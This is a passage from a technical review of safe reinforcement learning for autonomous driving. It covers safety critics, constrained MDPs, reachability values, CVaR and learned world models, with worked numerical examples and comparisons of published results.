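Jiang, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *EDRF* that simple motion forecasts are often unrealistic, and they build a risk field from several predicted paths for each vehicle. Using several paths accounts for a driver who might turn or go straight, but not for how the driver responds to the agent unless the prediction also takes the agent's plan as an input. Learned world models can make predictions this way.

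Replayed traffic may matter less than these examples suggest. *NAVSIM* compared PDMS with scores from 15-second simulations in which the planner could keep revising its plan. Replacing the recorded cars there with reactive ones had little effect on how well the two scores agreed. However, the reactive cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model along the centre of their lanes, so they could brake for the agent but not swerve or block it from merging.

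### Coefficients and double counting

Designers still have to set weights by hand when the reward includes predicted risk. Abouelazm and colleagues list 21 parameters for their reward, including response times, braking limits and the exponents of the ellipse. Liu's risk field and reward together have 13 coefficients.

Some of these numbers have a physical meaning, which makes them easier to justify than an arbitrary collision penalty. Liu proposes calibrating them from traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits in RSS, with different values for wet or icy roads. Neither proposal settles how much weight risk should have relative to progress. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 competition stayed in the same order when progress, TTC and comfort had equal weights. That supports PDMS as a way of ranking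 finished planners, but a planner trained with different weights might still drive differently.

Separate risk terms can also penalize the same danger more than once. Liu's field includes the car's distance from the centre of its lane and a term for comfort, and the reward deducts points again for lane position and jerk. The agent may avoid a useful swerve because swerving is penalized twice. Two terms for close following could similarly make an agent follow too far behind. Abouelazm and colleagues avoid this double penalty by leaving headway out of their comfort term, since their risk term already covers it. Their risk penalty also can't exceed 1 point per step, however many vehicles are nearby.

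Even a single risk term can make an agent too cautious if nothing balances it. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work assumed that a car should follow the path of least risk through the field, which can make driving hesitant and inefficient. They therefore include efficiency in the reward. The junction experiment suggests that risk and efficiency can be balanced, since none of the agents with the risk term ran out of time. In the densest traffic, they averaged 2.8 metres per second, compared with 2.9 for agents without the term.

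### Beyond the window

When a planner trains on PDMS, each plan receives one score for a four-second window, and training ignores anything that happens afterwards. A crash at five seconds has no effect unless the TTC check catches it. Four seconds is often enough warning, though. If a car travelling at a constant speed v wouldn't reach a stationary obstacle within the window, the obstacle is more than 4v metres away. The car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop at a deceleration of a, so if it brakes at once, it can stop before the obstacle as long as v is no more than 8a. On a dry road, where a is about 8 metres per second squared, this limit is above any normal driving speed.

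On ice, a may be only 1, and the limit drops to 8 metres per second. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) towards a stopped lorry 80 metres ahead. The car needs 98 metres to stop, so its state is already irrecoverable unless it can steer around the lorry. A plan to continue at the same speed ends 24 metres short of the lorry, with a TTC of 1.7 seconds. If the TTC threshold is one second, the plan receives the maximum safety score.

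A longer window would catch this case. *NAVSIM* found that PDMS agreed better with the 15-second simulations as the window grew from two seconds to eight. But it also notes that motion eight seconds ahead is hard to predict in uncertain situations, so a designer who extends the window has to rely on less accurate forecasts.

The second version of NAVSIM adds another stage instead. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes how the benchmark prepares several follow-up scenes in advance and has the planner drive from each of them. The final score is

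S = S₁ × Σⱼ wⱼ S₂ⱼ

S₁ is the score for the first plan, and S₂ⱼ is the score for follow-up scene j. The weight wⱼ is larger for scenes that start close to where the first plan ended. A plan that leaves the car in a bad position can therefore lose points even if nothing goes wrong in the first four seconds. A hazard that develops after the second stage still has no effect on the score. The benchmark also ignores any violation that the human driver committed in the same scene, so a planner can copy a risky habit without losing points.

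The agent that Abouelazm and colleagues trained has no such cut-off, because it receives a risk penalty at every step and its value function adds up later penalties. How far ahead it accounts for risk depends on the discount factor and how accurately it has learned its value function.

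## Learning the long-run accident risk of each action

A reward that includes risk combines progress and danger in one number, so a value of 40 might mean a slow, safe trip or a fast one with a fair chance of a crash. Some methods leave the task reward unchanged and train a second function to estimate only future danger. The agent can then reject an action that is too risky, however much progress it would bring. The designer can also give the second function its own discount factor and train it on different data.

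### Safety critics

Researchers call this second function a safety critic. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains one with the recursion

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if state s is already an accident and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the agent's current policy takes in the next state, s′. The risk is 1 if an accident has happened, and otherwise it is the discounted average risk of the next state and action. Because of the factor (1 − c), only the first accident counts, which keeps Q between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability that the agent ever has an accident.

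Suppose an agent is about to overtake on a country road. There is a 5% chance that an oncoming car will appear, and the risk of a crash is then 40%. Otherwise it is 0.1%. With γ = 0.99, the risk of overtaking is

0.99 × (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021

An agent with a risk limit of 1% would stay where it is, even though the road ahead is still empty. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) applies such a limit. It trains the critic first and then lets the agent learn new tasks using only actions that the critic rates as low-risk. On simulated control problems, the agent failed much less often during training than agents using earlier methods. *Recovery RL* instead uses the critic to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over.

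A critic can be badly wrong about actions the agent has rarely tried, and an agent seeking reward may pick those that wrongly look safe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) therefore trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, train two critics for junctions without traffic lights and use the higher risk estimate. If it exceeds the limit, their method adjusts the action in small steps until the risk is acceptable or the method reaches a maximum number of steps. In the second case, the car carries out the action even though its estimated risk is still above the limit.

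The risk estimate also depends on the policy, so a high estimate does not prove that a state is irrecoverable. If an agent always brakes late, its critic will assign high risk to many states that a better driver could escape.

### Learning from rare collisions

*ScenePilot* needed shaping because collisions were too rare to train its risk estimate. The shaped target adds a potential F(s) = κ/d, where d is the distance to the nearest of the vehicles that the system controls. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.95, the target is

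y = c + γQ(s′) + γF(s′) − F(s)

The two new terms add 0.006 to the target when the distance shrinks from 10 metres to 9, and 0.067 when it shrinks from 4 metres to 3. Frames before a collision now have their own training signal. The network learns the true risk minus F, so *ScenePilot* adds F back before using the estimate.

As with potential-based reward shaping, the correct answer stays the same. This is like starting with the guess that risk equals 1/d and then correcting it. The guess doesn't help with a queue hidden behind a van, because the distance to the van doesn't change. It can also make the estimate too high. The network can only output numbers between 0 and 1, so the final estimate can never be lower than 1/d. If d is in metres, a car driving harmlessly 2 metres away gets a risk of at least 50%. This bias would be more serious in a critic that controlled a car than in *ScenePilot*,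 which uses the estimate to train the traffic that tests a driving agent.

Another remedy is to show the agent its rare collisions more often. *ScenePilot* fine-tunes a driving agent on its difficult scenarios and draws a fifth of each training batch from a small store of collisions. The agent's collision rate on held-out routes fell from 85% to 7%, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the stored collisions from that of the scenarios. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, found that their risk signal was usually close to zero, with occasional spikes. Their agent replays an experience more often if its estimates of reward or risk were far off.

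### A limit instead of a penalty

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives the agent a reward r to maximise and a separate cost c to keep below a limit η:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ η

If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, η is the highest crash probability allowed per trip. A limit of 0.001, which allows one crash in 1,000 trips, is much easier to interpret than a penalty of 100 points.

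Training usually turns the limit back into a penalty, but one that adjusts itself. Writing J_R for the expected return and J_C for the expected cost, the algorithm solves

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R − λ(J_C − η)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

The penalty λ can overshoot. In the two-action example from Massiani and colleagues, the agent switches actions at a penalty of 10, so λ may keep crossing 10 if the limit permits some risk. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, reduce overshoot by also considering how long the violation has lasted and whether the cost is rising.

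*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests a CMDP in the simulator highway-env. The agent has to merge onto a motorway within a 70-metre zone, among cars that start at 17 to 27 metres per second. The cost covers collisions, unnecessary manoeuvres and predicted trouble, such as running out of road or finding the target lane occupied. The limit on this cost is between 0 and 0.1, depending on the traffic density and how much risk the passenger accepts.

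The full system also learns from n-step returns and has a shield, which predicts the result of each action and replaces unsafe ones, usually with braking. The researchers tested versions with and without these parts in 400 runs at each traffic density. The crash counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Crashes in dense, medium and light traffic | Average cost, dense traffic | Time to merge, dense traffic |
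|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4, 3, 2 | 0.44 | 11.6 s |
| Constraint | 1, 2, 2 | 0.23 | 12.1 s |
| Constraint and shield | 4, 3, 1 | 0.02 | 12.3 s |
| Constraint, shield and n-step returns | 1, 2, 2 | 0.02 | 11.9 s |
| PPO, no constraint or shield | 1, 7, 3 | 0.01 | 12.4 s |

The constraint roughly halved the average cost in dense traffic, and the shield removed most of the remaining cost. The crash counts are much weaker evidence. The constraint alone reduced crashes from 9 to 5 in 1,200 runs, which could easily be chance. PPO had the lowest cost in dense traffic but the most crashes overall, so a low cost doesn't reliably mean few crashes.

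With the constraint alone, the average cost in dense traffic was also more than twice the highest limit the system can set. The comparison is inexact because the limit applies to a discounted estimate, while the test figure may not be discounted. The agents had also trained in medium traffic. Even so, setting a limit during training does not guarantee that the finished agent will stay within it.

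A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the average accident risk, so it can allow a few reckless decisions. An agent that drives perfectly on 99 trips and is certain to crash on the hundredth still meets a crash limit of 1% of trips. Leng and colleagues address this by checking the critic's risk estimate for each action.

### A short-sighted cost

Discounting can make a cost understate distant accidents, just as it can make a reward neglect distant outcomes. With γ = 0.9 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a crash that is certain to happen in three seconds has a discounted cost of 0.04. If the limit is 0.05, the constraint permits an action that leads to the crash. The multiplier λ doesn't correct this, because it falls whenever the discounted cost is below the limit.

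The problem is worse if the algorithm measures cost only from the start of a trip. Suppose an agent crashes at the end of every one-minute drive. At γ = 0.99, the discounted cost from the start is 0.002. Li and colleagues avoid this extreme case by averaging the critic's estimates over states from the whole drive. In this example, the average would be about 0.17.

Because the cost has its own critic, a designer can extend the cost's effective horizon without changing the reward's discount factor. For trips that end, the cost needs no discounting. The learning problems that come with a high γ remain and are harder to overcome when the signal is as rare as a crash.

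The cost formula can also be myopic. In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier constrained methods for using fixed rules to turn the current speed or distance into a cost. In their example, a neighbouring car drives straight on in one scene and intends to turn in another. Such a rule gives both scenes the same cost if the cars are in the same positions. A cost critic could still learn that the second scene leads to higher costs later, but only if the observation contains some sign of the turn.

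Li and Okhrin include predicted risk in the cost itself. At each point along a planned path, they multiply the probability of a collision by the expected harm, and they use the highest result as the cost. Their plans last two seconds at most, so the critic has to account for any later risk.

### The worst margin still to come

A sum of costs can treat ten near misses as equivalent to one crash. Reachability learning keeps only the worst moment. It starts from a safety margin l(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum clearance. The margin is positive in safe states and negative after a failure. The value of a state is

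V(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The maximum selects the action with the best future, and the minimum takes the smaller of the current margin and the lowest margin on that future path. If the value is negative while the current margin is still positive, the state is irrecoverable.

Suppose that even the best actions lead to margins of 20, 12, 5 and −1 in four successive states. The last state has a value of −1. The state before it has a value of min{5, −1}, which is also −1, and so on back to the first state, which has a value of −1 even though its margin is 20. If braking in the first state led to margins of 14, 9 and 8 instead, its value would be 8. The same failure would lower the first state's value just as much if it were 300 steps away instead of three.

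This idea comes from control theory, where engineers call it Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the strict version, in which the agent must stay safe under the worst possible disturbance. The traditional method calculates the value at every point on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables, so six variables with 100 points each require a trillion grid points.

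Learning the values from experience avoids the grid, but the equation above doesn't have a unique solution. For a parked car whose margin is always 20, it becomes V = min{20, V}, and every number up to 20 satisfies it. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues solved this problem with a discounted form:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The only solution for the parked car is now 20. The drawback is that the present margin influences the value again. The table shows the effect on the earlier example.

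| Margin now | Exact value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | 2.76 | −0.60 |
| 12 | −1 | 0.84 | −0.81 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.40 | −0.94 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At γ = 0.9, the first two states look safe although failure is unavoidable. At γ = 0.99, every state's value has the right sign, but only because the failure is close. If the margin stayed at 20 for 30 steps and then dropped to −1, the first state's value would be 4.5, and the discount factor would have to exceed 0.998 to make it negative. A similar problem arises when a car follows a van at a steady distance towards a hidden queue.

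Training therefore often starts with a lower γ and raises it towards 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted forms for changing what the value means to make learning converge. It proposes a form that preserves the correct boundary between safe and unsafe states, and its numerical results closely match the traditional solutions.

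Slow learning is a separate problem, since each update passes information about a failure back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst safety margin over a random number of steps, with a mean of up to 100, before relying on the next estimate. In simulation, with a humanoid robot that had to keep its balance, this method gave 99.98% of the longest possible warning before a fall, compared with 22% for the discounted one-step method. Of the states that led to a fall, it rated 0.2% as safe, while the one-step method rated 49% as safe.

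Both methods had only 2,000 training updates, so the one-step method might have caught up with more training. The new method kept its advantage when the researchers threw balls at a real robot, but the results were weaker. It gave 74% of the possible warning, compared with 14% for the one-step method, and still rated 31% of the states that led to a failure as safe. Chen and colleagues also evaluate a fixed policy, so their value predicts whether that policy will fail, not whether a better one could avoid failure.

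Jiang and colleagues apply reachability to a car that has to steer around an obstacle on a slippery road. A swerve can miss the obstacle and still put the car into a skid, so their margin combines the distance to the obstacle with the car's stability. They learn the reachability values from recordings of a real vehicle driving at its limits, then convert them into a CMDP cost that is zero in states with a safe value and rises to 1 as the value gets worse.

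This cost begins when a crash becomes unavoidable rather than when it happens, so discounting shrinks it over fewer steps. In simulation and with a real vehicle, the agent reached its goal more often and kept larger margins than the comparison methods. However, it controlled only the steering while a separate controller held the speed, so the experiments don't test whether such an agent would slow down before an emergency.

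No policy can guarantee that an agent never fails from an irrecoverable state, so the agent needs a different goal there. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) has the agent maximise reward where it can stay safe and focus on recovery where it cannot. Both goals depend on accurate value estimates. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that learning these takes many samples, which is a serious difficulty for an agent that is supposed to stay safe while collecting them.

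### The worst few per cent of outcomes

The strict version of reachability ignores how likely a failure is. If the car ahead could stop dead at any moment, a worst-case rule requires a very long gap all the time. An average has the opposite weakness, since many good trips can outweigh a rare disaster. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two, as the average outcome over the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x.

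Suppose one plan always returns 9, while another returns 10 in 95% of cases and −10 in the other 5%. Both have a mean return of 9, so an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer either. Over the worst 5% of cases, the first plan averages 9 and the second −10. Over the worst 10%, the second plan averages 0, because half of those cases return 10. The choice of fraction therefore determines how cautious the agent is.

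To calculate CVaR, the agent has to learn the distribution of returns, not just their mean. One common method gives the network 20 or more outputs for each action, each estimating a different quantile. The 5% quantile, for example, is the return that only 5% of outcomes fall below. The algorithm raises its estimate of this quantile by 0.05 of a small step when a sampled return is above the estimate, and lowers it by 0.95 of a step when the return is below. These adjustments balance when 5% of the returns fall below the estimate.

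The agent doesn't have to wait for the end of a trip to get these samples. The Bellman equation has a version for whole distributions:

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′)

Z is the random return, and the two sides have the same distribution. The algorithm multiplies the next state's quantiles by γ, adds the reward and uses the results as samples. Averaging the quantiles in the lowest 5% gives the CVaR. Because the returns are still discounted, a crash beyond the effective horizon has little effect even on the worst quantile.

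Li and colleagues suggest using CVaR to prevent the remaining collisions in their merging task, but they don't test it. RiSE-Drive, which the next section covers, uses CVaR.

The main difficulty is the number of samples needed. An agent that tries the second plan 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing a bad outcome. In that case, it would estimate the worst-5% average as 10 and prefer this plan to the safe one.

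Crashes are usually much rarer than that. Suppose a plan returns −10 on one trip in 10,000 and 10 on all the others. The worst 5% of 10,000 trips is 500 trips, one of which is a crash, so their average return is 9.96. The agent would have to average over only the worst 0.01% for the crash to dominate, and 10,000 trips provide about one example of a crash. Estimating the crash rate to within roughly 10% takes about 100 crashes, or a million trips.

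## Simulating possible futures with a learned model

An agent may need about a million trips to estimate how often a rare crash happens, but far fewer to learn how a van slows down when it brakes. An agent whose world model has learned this can predict that holding its speed behind a braking van will end in a collision, even if it has never been in one.

### From one predicted step to a whole future

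Suppose an agent is driving at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a van at the same speed, when the van starts to brake at 8 metres per second squared. A method that uses a world model goes through five steps:

1. It learns the dynamics. A network trains on recorded driving to predict the next state from the current state and action. From ordinary traffic, it learns that a van braking this hard loses 0.8 metres per second in every 0.1-second step.
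2. It proposes actions, such as holding speed or braking.
3. It rolls each action forward. The network predicts the next state, takes that prediction as its new input and repeats. Researchers call the resulting chain of predictions a rollout. If the agent holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 26 metres after 10 steps and disappears during the 28th. If the agent brakes as hard as the van, the gap stays at 30 metres.
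4. It scores the predicted states with the reward function, which here deducts points for the collision.
5. It uses the scores. The agent can add the predicted steps to its training data and improve its policy, or it can compare the scores and carry out the best action immediately.

The recorded driving doesn't have to include a crash, because Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer supplies a test for unsafe states, such as whether two vehicles overlap. The program can then detect a collision the first time one appears in a rollout.

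The model still has to learn from data how often dangerous events begin. If no van in the recordings ever stopped suddenly, a car following one at 30 metres will look safe in every rollout. A queue of traffic hidden by the van will also be missing from the rollouts unless the observations contain some sign of it.

### Assuming the worst of several models

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), adds a safety penalty to MBPO, a 2019 algorithm that already trained on short rollouts. After each episode, SMBPO retrains an ensemble of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Each network predicts an average next state and how much the outcome might vary. Where the networks disagree, the agent probably has too little data.

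The algorithm then picks states from the agent's real experience and predicts the 10 steps that follow each one, using a randomly chosen network for each step. The value function and policy train on a mixture of 10% real and 90% predicted steps. A predicted state that fails the engineer's safety test receives a large penalty, whose size comes from the lemma in the section on discounting.

The lemma assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. To allow for an imperfect model, Thomas and colleagues have the model predict a set of possible next states, T(s, a), and judge each action by the worst of them:

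Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over s′ in T(s, a) of maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The Bellmin operator is named for the minimum it adds to the Bellman equation, which values each action by the worst next state that any of the learned networks predicts. Suppose two networks disagree about what happens after each action. If the agent holds its speed, the next state is worth 40 according to one network and −20 according to the other. If it brakes, the two values are 8 and 4. Holding speed has the higher average, 10 against 6, but braking has the higher minimum, 4 against −20, so the agent brakes under the Bellmin operator.

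The safety theorem says that the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe if two conditions hold. The set must always contain the true next state, and at least one action must have a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the return from receiving the lowest ordinary reward forever. By the lemma, the penalty is large enough to keep the true value of every unsafe action below that threshold. Pessimistic values are never higher than true ones, so only a safe action can have a pessimistic value that reaches the threshold.

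In unfamiliar states, the set may have to be very large to include the truth. The worst case then looks so bad that no action reaches the threshold, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested averages over the networks instead of using the Bellmin operator, because taking the minimum made the agent too cautious to explore. In the example above, it would hold its speed. The theorem therefore supports the general approach but doesn't cover the experiments.

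The simulated robots in those experiments were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. SMBPO earned returns similar to or higher than those of four methods that learn without a world model, including *Recovery RL* and *Learning to be Safe*, and had far fewer violations during training. The same algorithm without the safety penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations.

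The comparison may overstate the benefit of SMBPO's learned model. The four rival methods used safety critics with a discount factor of 0.5 or 0.6, which gives an effective horizon of 2 to 2.5 steps. Thomas and colleagues followed the tuning procedure from *Recovery RL* but tried no discount factor above 0.7 for these methods. SMBPO used 0.99, so some of its advantage may come from its longer horizon.

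### Errors that grow with every step

SMBPO's rollouts ideally cover the longest delay between an irrecoverable state and the accident. For a car at 25 metres per second, that is about 30 steps of 0.1 seconds. But longer rollouts are less accurate, because each prediction starts from the previous one, including its errors. Shorter rollouts can still help, since the value function estimates what happens after the last predicted step.

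Suppose a model underestimates the van's braking by 0.5 metres per second squared. Its predicted position for the van is off by 0.25 metres after one second, 1 metre after two seconds and 2.25 metres after three, when the van has almost stopped. A real model's error can be even larger, because its earlier errors may lead to predicted situations unlike any in its training data.

The method in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, called GTR2L, shortens its rollouts when the model is unsure. The number of steps is

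m = −u · σ + m_base

rounded down and kept between a minimum and a maximum. Here σ is the model's uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, and u sets how strongly it matters. With m_base = 10 and u = 8, for example, the agent looks 8 steps ahead when σ is 0.25 but only 2 steps ahead when σ is 0.9.

GTR2L also tries to predict how other drivers will respond to each other and to the agent, using an idea from game theory called K-level reasoning. A level-0 network predicts the next scene from the current scene and the agent's action. A level-1 network predicts it again with the level-0 result as an extra input, so it can account for a driver who brakes because someone is about to pull out. Higher levels repeat the process. In the formulas, each level passes a whole predicted scene to the next and doesn't calculate each driver's best choice, so the networks still have to learn from data how people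 react.

The researchers tested GTR2L in closed-loop simulations, where the agent's actions change what it meets next, using the traffic simulator SUMO. The table gives results for a road with two sets of traffic lights in heavy traffic and for a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway. SAC is a standard learning algorithm, and FNI-RL is an earlier safe-driving method that also uses a world model.

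| Agent | Collisions, traffic lights | Collisions, long route | Success, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following rules (IDM) | 3% | 32% | 46% |
| SAC | 26% | 24% | 72% |
| SAC with a cost limit | 21% | 17% | 81% |
| SMBPO | 16% | 19% | 79% |
| FNI-RL | 9% | 12% | 88% |
| GTR2L | 3% | 5% | 95% |

(The paper's text gives GTR2L collision rates of 1% or less, but its table of results lists the figures above.)

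SMBPO did no better on the long route than an agent with a cost limit and no world model, so having a model isn't enough. GTR2L did much better, and the researchers removed parts of it to find out why. Late in training on the long route, the full version collided in 6% of episodes. Removing K-level reasoning raised that rate by 5 percentage points, and removing both K-level reasoning and variable rollouts raised it by 7.5. K-level reasoning, which predicts interactions, therefore seems to matter more than varying rollout length.

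Shortening rollouts has a drawback for an agent that should anticipate danger. Uncertainty is often highest when something unusual is happening, and that is when GTR2L looks least far ahead. The method partly compensates by adding uncertainty to its risk estimate:

risk = 0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty

Predicted cost and uncertainty both lie between 0 and 1, and the limit on average risk is 0.5. An action with maximum uncertainty and no predicted cost has a risk score of only 0.1, so uncertainty alone can't push an action over the limit. GTR2L also treats nearby vehicles as closer than predicted when the model's uncertainty is high. Removing this safeguard raised the collision rate by 3.5 points.

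In a second set of closed-loop tests, GTR2L drove on a motorway in the CARLA simulator, where the car ahead suddenly stopped or another car cut in. It succeeded more often than ten licensed drivers who used a steering wheel and pedals in the same simulator. But GTR2L had trained for 1,000 episodes in a scenario built around such emergencies, so the result doesn't show that it would prepare for an emergency it had rarely met.

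Another way to limit growing errors is to combine each new prediction with several earlier ones, as *Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does. Over ten-second rollouts, this reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video from 697 to 559. The improvement was modest, and the researchers still limited the rollouts used to train the driving policy to three seconds.

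They then trained the policy further in CARLA itself, where the model's errors no longer matter. Adding this stage to a basic version of the system raised its success rate from 45% to 58%. The stage also used a different learning algorithm, so the gain doesn't come only from training in CARLA. The full system completed 63% of routes in closed-loop tests on the Bench2Drive benchmark, compared with 53% for the best earlier method that used a world model.

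### Models that predict safe endings

Longer training or better memory won't help if the data leave out the outcomes that matter. Most driving data come from careful drivers, who usually resolve a dangerous situation before anyone is hurt. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that a model trained on such recordings learns what follows a dangerous moment only from cases that ended well.

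The researchers tested this with dashcam videos of 100 real accidents. They gave each model a single frame from shortly before the collision, along with the path the camera car then took, and had it generate the next few seconds of video. When the frame came from half a second before impact, by which point the danger was usually obvious, the well-known world models Vista and GEM generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases, respectively.

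The other videos showed no crash. Most often, the camera car slowed down or stopped, although the path it was given led straight into the collision. In other videos, the vehicle ahead moved off at the same speed as the camera car, so the gap never closed. Some vehicles swerved away, and some vanished.

An ensemble like SMBPO's doesn't solve this problem. If every network has trained on the same safe recordings, they may all predict that the crash won't happen, which makes the prediction look reliable. The safety theorem then doesn't apply either, because the true next state is missing from the set of predictions.

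To fix this, the researchers trained a new model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and accident footage, including more than 6,000 crash clips. They also gave errors more weight in the parts of the picture that contained other road users. The new model generated a collision in 86% of the accident cases.

A model trained on so many crashes might predict them where none occur. On 50 collision-free clips from the accident dataset, the new model generated a crash in 8%, compared with 2% for the older models. On 100 clips of routine driving, none of the models did so in more than 1%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be too high on a real road. If one clip in 10,000 were about to end in a crash, that rate would produce more than 100 false alarms for every crash the model correctly predicted. A test with 100 clips is too small to tell whether the true rate is 1% or 0.1%.

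### Synthetic crashes and their effect on the policy

Accident videos show what a crash looks like from one camera, but they rarely include precise measurements of where everything was. In 2026, *AD-R1* instead made synthetic crashes from recordings of safe driving. The researchers chose a collision point in a recorded scene, such as another vehicle or a wall, and gradually bent the car's path towards it. At step k of K, the car's position is

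p = (1 − w) · p_inertia + w · p_intercept, with w = (k/K)²

The first position is where the car would be if it kept its momentum, and the second is where it would be on a straight line to the collision. The weight w grows slowly at first, so the car appears to drift off course rather than swerve suddenly.

The world model divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts which ones will be occupied over the next three seconds. The Risk Foreseeing Benchmark, built to test whether the model can predict danger, contains 450 clips in which the car follows an unsafe path. Its main measure is the overlap between predicted and actual occupied space along that path. A model that predicts an empty road where there should be a wall gets a low score. Another measure checks whether other road users stay in the predicted scene, since models biased toward safe outcomes tend to remove them.

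The researchers varied the share of synthetic crashes in the training data. They then used each resulting model to train a driving policy, which they tested on NAVSIM with the PDMS, the four-second driving score described in the section on predicted risk.

| Share of synthetic crashes | Overlap along the car's path | Overlap in the whole scene | PDMS of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.2% | 21.0% | 85.3 |
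| 10% | 38.1% | 35.4% | 88.2 |
| 20% | 45.9% | 40.2% | 89.8 |
| 50% | 46.1% | 38.5% | 87.4 |

Predictions along the car's path kept improving as the share of crashes rose, but only slightly after 20%. At 50%, predictions of the whole scene got worse, which the researchers attribute to the simplified physics of the synthetic clips.

The first row suggests that training with a biased model can make a policy worse. The policy appears to be DiffusionDrive, an existing planner that scored 88.1 before this training. If so, training it with a model whose training data contained no crashes lowered its score by almost 3 points. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely, even when they score well only because the model is wrong about them. For example, if an obstacle disappears from the model's predicted future, driving through it earns a high score for progress.

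With the best mixture, the policy's collision rate fell only from 1.8% to 1.6%. Removing the safety penalties from the reward brought the rate back to 1.8%, which suggests that the penalties caused the small improvement. All these driving scores come from NAVSIM's recorded traffic. The closed-loop reinforcement learning in the title of *AD-R1* refers to the training inside the world model, not to these tests.

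GTR2L limits the harm from model errors by training its value function only on real experience in the simulator. It uses predicted steps only for the policy and the safety limits. A wrong prediction can still make the policy worse, but it doesn't enter the training data for the value function, which evaluates the policy's actions.

### Choosing an action while driving

An agent can also use its world model while driving, to compare possible actions before taking one. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested this on 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two planners proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. Choosing between them with Vista's predictions gave an average PDMS of 0.64 out of 1. Using the new model's predictions raised the average to 0.78, and always choosing correctly would have given 0.96.

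They also recorded a research van as a safety operator drove it towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. In each of six trials, the models had to choose at ten moments whether to drive on or brake. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model chose to brake every time, while Vista did so in 30% of cases. Before the dummy moved, Vista always chose to drive on, and the new model did so in 90% of cases.

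These choices had no effect on the van, so this wasn't a closed-loop test. The scoring also gave no credit for precaution. In some trials the dummy came out from behind a parked car, yet the researchers counted it as a mistake to brake before the dummy appeared. An agent that slowed for every parked car that could hide someone would have scored lower.

A learned model may not be necessary for short forecasts. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) compares one with the simplest alternative, which assumes that every other vehicle keeps its speed and direction. Every half second, the agent chooses between changing lanes, speeding up, slowing down and carrying on. A program turns each action's two-second forecast into a short warning such as "collision within 1.5 s", and a language model then picks an action. Neither the forecaster nor the language model learns from a reward, so the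 experiment tests the forecasts separately from reinforcement learning.

At a roundabout, the learned model was more accurate than the constant-velocity forecast. In an offline test, the model missed 7.5% of dangerous actions and gave false alarms for 1.1% of safe ones. The forecast missed 29% and gave false alarms for 13%, because cars on a roundabout don't travel in straight lines.

The difference almost disappeared in closed-loop tests, where the agent was driving. The next table shows how often it collided, first when merging in a simulator and then on motorways where most of the other cars replayed real recorded journeys. The recorded cars could brake when the agent got in their way.

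| Forecast | Collisions when merging | Collisions in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Constant velocity | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Learned model | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Copy of the simulator | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Using any forecast made a very large difference, but the two practical forecasts, constant-velocity and learned, performed too similarly to distinguish. In a closed-loop test at the roundabout, the agent avoided every collision with either one. The learned model mainly helped by preventing unnecessary caution. When a passenger asked the car to stop at the roundabout, the constant-velocity forecast classified slowing down as dangerous in 87% of decisions because it assumed that the car behind would never brake. The agent took 8.3 seconds to stop with that forecast and 2.2 seconds with the learned model.

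A two-second forecast also misses longer-term risks. With the learned model, the agent had 12 collisions in the merging test. In eight of them, a car was trapped near the end of the slip road, and every available action had looked dangerous for several decisions. The forecast detected the danger too late for the agent to escape. To avoid these crashes, the agent would have had to find a gap earlier, when the next two seconds still looked safe.

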